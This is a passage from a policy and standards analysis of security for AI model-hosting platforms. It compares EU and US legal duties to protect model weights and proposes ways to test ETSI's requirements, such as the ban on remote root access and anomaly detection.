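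Article 55 applies more directly to the platform. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). The accompanying recital (artificialintelligenceact.eu) suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, with both digital and physical access controls. It refers to the model's whole lifecycle, so the duty probably covers the servers that answer users as well as those that trained the model. A provider that rents those servers has a legal duty to secure a building it doesn't control, so it needs a contract that lets it inspect the site.

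*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies legal problems in the wording of both articles and concludes that they require resilience against disruptions to performance. That interpretation fits tampering better than theft, because stealing a model doesn't affect how the original performs. The Act still covers theft to some extent, since Article 15 mentions confidentiality attacks and the recital to Article 55 mentions model theft.

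Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, for example by requesting information or recalling a model (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Providers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show how they comply. But following the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for these models.

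Two other EU laws apply whether or not a platform runs AI. The NIS2 Directive requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage cyber risks. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of hardware and software products sold in the EU to design them securely and fix vulnerabilities. It lists hypervisors among the important products that need an outside assessment. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and to meet most of the other requirements from 11 December 2027.

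The Cyber Resilience Act legally requires the repair of known vulnerabilities, which ETSI's security clauses omit. But it applies to each product separately, not to the platform as a whole. It may also not cover accelerators that a cloud company builds only for its own data centres, because the company doesn't sell them.

### American law

State laws in the US focus on developers of the largest models. Illinois became the third state with such a law, after California and New York, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar, except that Illinois also requires independent audits. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow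 it.

In Illinois, the framework must cover cybersecurity for unreleased model weights, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. This includes the weights of a model that the public can use only through a website. The framework must also address the adoption of national, international and industry standards. This could make a voluntary specification binding, because a developer that commits to ETSI's specification in its framework has to keep that commitment.

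The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and the annual audit do not become compulsory until 1 January 2028. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* links the protection of weights to the 2027 date and seems to overlook the later deadline. The audit applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is only about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies that need an audit.

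The Illinois law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later modifications (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). A developer that builds an equally capable model with less computing is exempt, although that model's weights are just as attractive to a thief.

Developers write their own frameworks, so an auditor may confirm that a company kept its promises without deciding whether those promises were good enough. A company that promises "suitable encryption" will find the audit easier than one that promises no administrator can read its weights. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU code and partly on California's law, includes encryption of unreleased weights. But METR doesn't consider the template state of the art or enough to make the risks acceptable.

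The federal government has relied more on voluntary cooperation. Wilson Sonsini describes an executive order directing several departments and security agencies to take a more active role in AI risks. The law firm considers the Illinois law more open to a federal challenge than the other two because of its audits. NIST's draft on AI data centres doesn't set requirements. The Pentagon may have more influence as a customer, since the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires it to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. Suppliers would have to follow that framework once it became part of their contracts.

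| Law | Who has the duty | What it protects | Applies from | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The AI system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The provider, or an outside body for some systems |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model and its physical infrastructure | 2 August 2025 | The European Commission |
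| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | Each hardware or software product | Mostly 11 December 2027 | The manufacturer, or an outside body for products such as hypervisors |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Unreleased weights | 1 January 2026 | The state's attorney general |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Large developers of frontier models | Unreleased weights | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later | An independent auditor and the attorney general |

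### What a supplier can declare

Neither these laws nor ETSI's specification includes a procedure for a supplier to show that its platform conforms to the specification. The closest thing is the checklist in the specification's Annex A, which has two blank columns for the supplier to state whether and how it meets each provision.

The checklist covers only the provisions borrowed from the consumer-device standard, such as those on default passwords. ETSI provides no similar form for the platform's own requirements, such as isolating accelerators. A buyer should ask for a list covering every provision in clauses 5.1 and 5.2.

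The first line of the checklist makes provision 5.0-1 of the consumer standard mandatory. This provision requires a manufacturer to record a reason for each recommendation it doesn't follow. If suppliers did the same for ETSI's platform recommendations, buyers could see why a platform has no intrusion detection, for example. But the provision applies only to the consumer standard's own recommendations, so a buyer would have to ask suppliers for these reasons too.

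A declaration is still only a claim by the supplier, and it is easier to test when the platform has interfaces that outsiders can use. ETSI notes that the internal connections between components aren't testable, but it also describes seven interfaces that applications can call, for tasks such as encrypting a file or reserving part of an accelerator. A tester can call these and check the results. ETSI doesn't define the format of the calls, so the tester would have to write new test software for each supplier.

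### Testing the ban on remote root access

ETSI prohibits remote access to any account with root privilege. A tester could check this as follows:

1. The supplier provides a platform in its normal configuration, with a list of all root accounts and all remote routes into the machine.
2. The tester searches for accounts and routes missing from the list.
3. The tester logs in to each root account at the machine itself, to confirm that the passwords and keys work.
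4. The tester tries the same accounts from another computer, through every route.
5. The tester repeats the attempts after a restart, after an update and in safe mode.
6. The platform passes if it refuses every remote attempt.

The tester tries three accounts on five routes, making 15 attempts in each of the four conditions, or 60 in all. The third step matters because a refusal proves nothing if the tester had the wrong password.

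Even for this test, the buyer and the supplier should first agree on two points that ETSI's text doesn't settle. The first is whether an administrator may log in remotely with an ordinary account and then switch to root with one command. The wording arguably allows this, but doing so defeats much of the purpose of the ban. The second is whether a login through the baseboard management controller counts as remote. The controller can show a distant administrator the same login screen as a monitor attached to the server, and the operating system treats that login as local. A tester should count it as remote, since the person could be in another country, but an operator may need such access to repair a broken server.

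### Testing "advanced anomaly detection"

ETSI also recommends "advanced anomaly detection algorithms tailored to model activities". Here a tester can only get part of the way:

1. The supplier identifies the detector, and the tester confirms that it is running and receives data about the model.
2. To check that the detector is tailored to models, the tester keeps the processor load steady and changes something specific to the model, such as the length of its answers. The detector's readings should change.
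3. The tester runs normal work for a week and counts the false alarms.
4. The tester stages 50 incidents that the supplier doesn't know about in advance. In some, a program reads the weights at an unusual time. In others, one account sends thousands of similar queries.
5. The tester counts how many incidents the detector reports and how long it takes.

The tester then has nothing to compare the results with, because ETSI sets no limits for this detector or for the one that screens queries. A detector that catches two of the 50 incidents has as strong a claim to conform as one that catches 48. The word "advanced" doesn't help the tester judge a detector, because a simple rule can work better than a complicated algorithm.

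A buyer can complete the test by adding limits to the contract, such as at least 45 of the 50 incidents detected within five minutes and no more than ten false alarms a week. But if the detector catches 45, its true detection rate for incidents of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. To distinguish a good detector from an excellent one, the buyer would have to stage several hundred incidents.

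### Laboratories, auditors and attestation

Suppliers already use other forms of assurance, and each could provide some of the evidence for a platform.

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating security products. The supplier writes down what its product is supposed to protect against, and an accredited laboratory examines the design and tries to defeat it. The certificate applies to one version in one configuration. If an evaluation took nine months and the supplier updated its GPU driver every month, the certificate would cover a driver nine versions old. The scheme suits parts that rarely change, such as a root of trust, much better than a whole AI platform.

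Cloud companies more often rely on audits of their organisation, such as those for SOC 2 reports or ISO 27001 certificates. An auditor interviews staff and examines a sample of records, which can reveal problems that no test of a machine would find, such as a former employee who still has a login. But a sample can miss rare failures. If a company made 400 changes to access rights in a year and four lacked approval, an auditor who checks 25 at random has a 77% chance of missing all four.

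A tenant that uses attestation to check a server every hour gets 8,760 results a year, whereas an annual audit gives one. But the attestation results cover only the software the server loaded, not whether the operator tests its backups or locks the server room.

These methods work best together. A laboratory can evaluate a version of the firmware, and the tenant can then set its attestation policy to accept only that version. This connects the laboratory's findings to the server the tenant is using, which a certificate alone can't do. The annual audit can concentrate on staff, buildings and procedures. When a security update is released, the tenant must still choose between the evaluated version and the repaired one, and should normally choose the repaired one.

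### Outcomes or measurements?

ETSI mostly specifies outcomes and lets designers choose the method, which allows for new hardware. A rule based on the bounce buffers in NVIDIA's current GPUs, for example, might have excluded newer designs that don't need them. Fixed numerical targets also encourage suppliers to focus on meeting them. If a rule required 45 detections out of 50 known incidents, a supplier could tune its detector to those incidents and ignore all others.

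But outcome-based wording gives an advantage to whoever interprets it. A small tenant has neither the expertise nor the bargaining power to dispute a large cloud company's reading. Careful suppliers suffer too, because they can't show buyers that their product is better than a weaker one sold with the same claim. The Chinese chip standard, which has a test for every provision, shows that measurable criteria are practical at least for a single component.

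The case for measurable criteria is stronger where failure is clearly defined, such as when one tenant can read another's memory or a platform exceeds its recovery time. For anomaly detection, a fixed pass mark would probably become outdated quickly. Requiring suppliers to publish their results from a common test would be more useful, because buyers could compare them and choose their own limits.

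ETSI could define tests for these requirements without rewriting the specification. For consumer devices, it keeps the requirements in EN 303 645 and describes how to assess them in a separate document, TS 103 701. A companion document for AI platforms could start with physical ports, root access and accelerator quotas, where a tester can already get a clear answer, and ETSI could update the tests as attacks improve.
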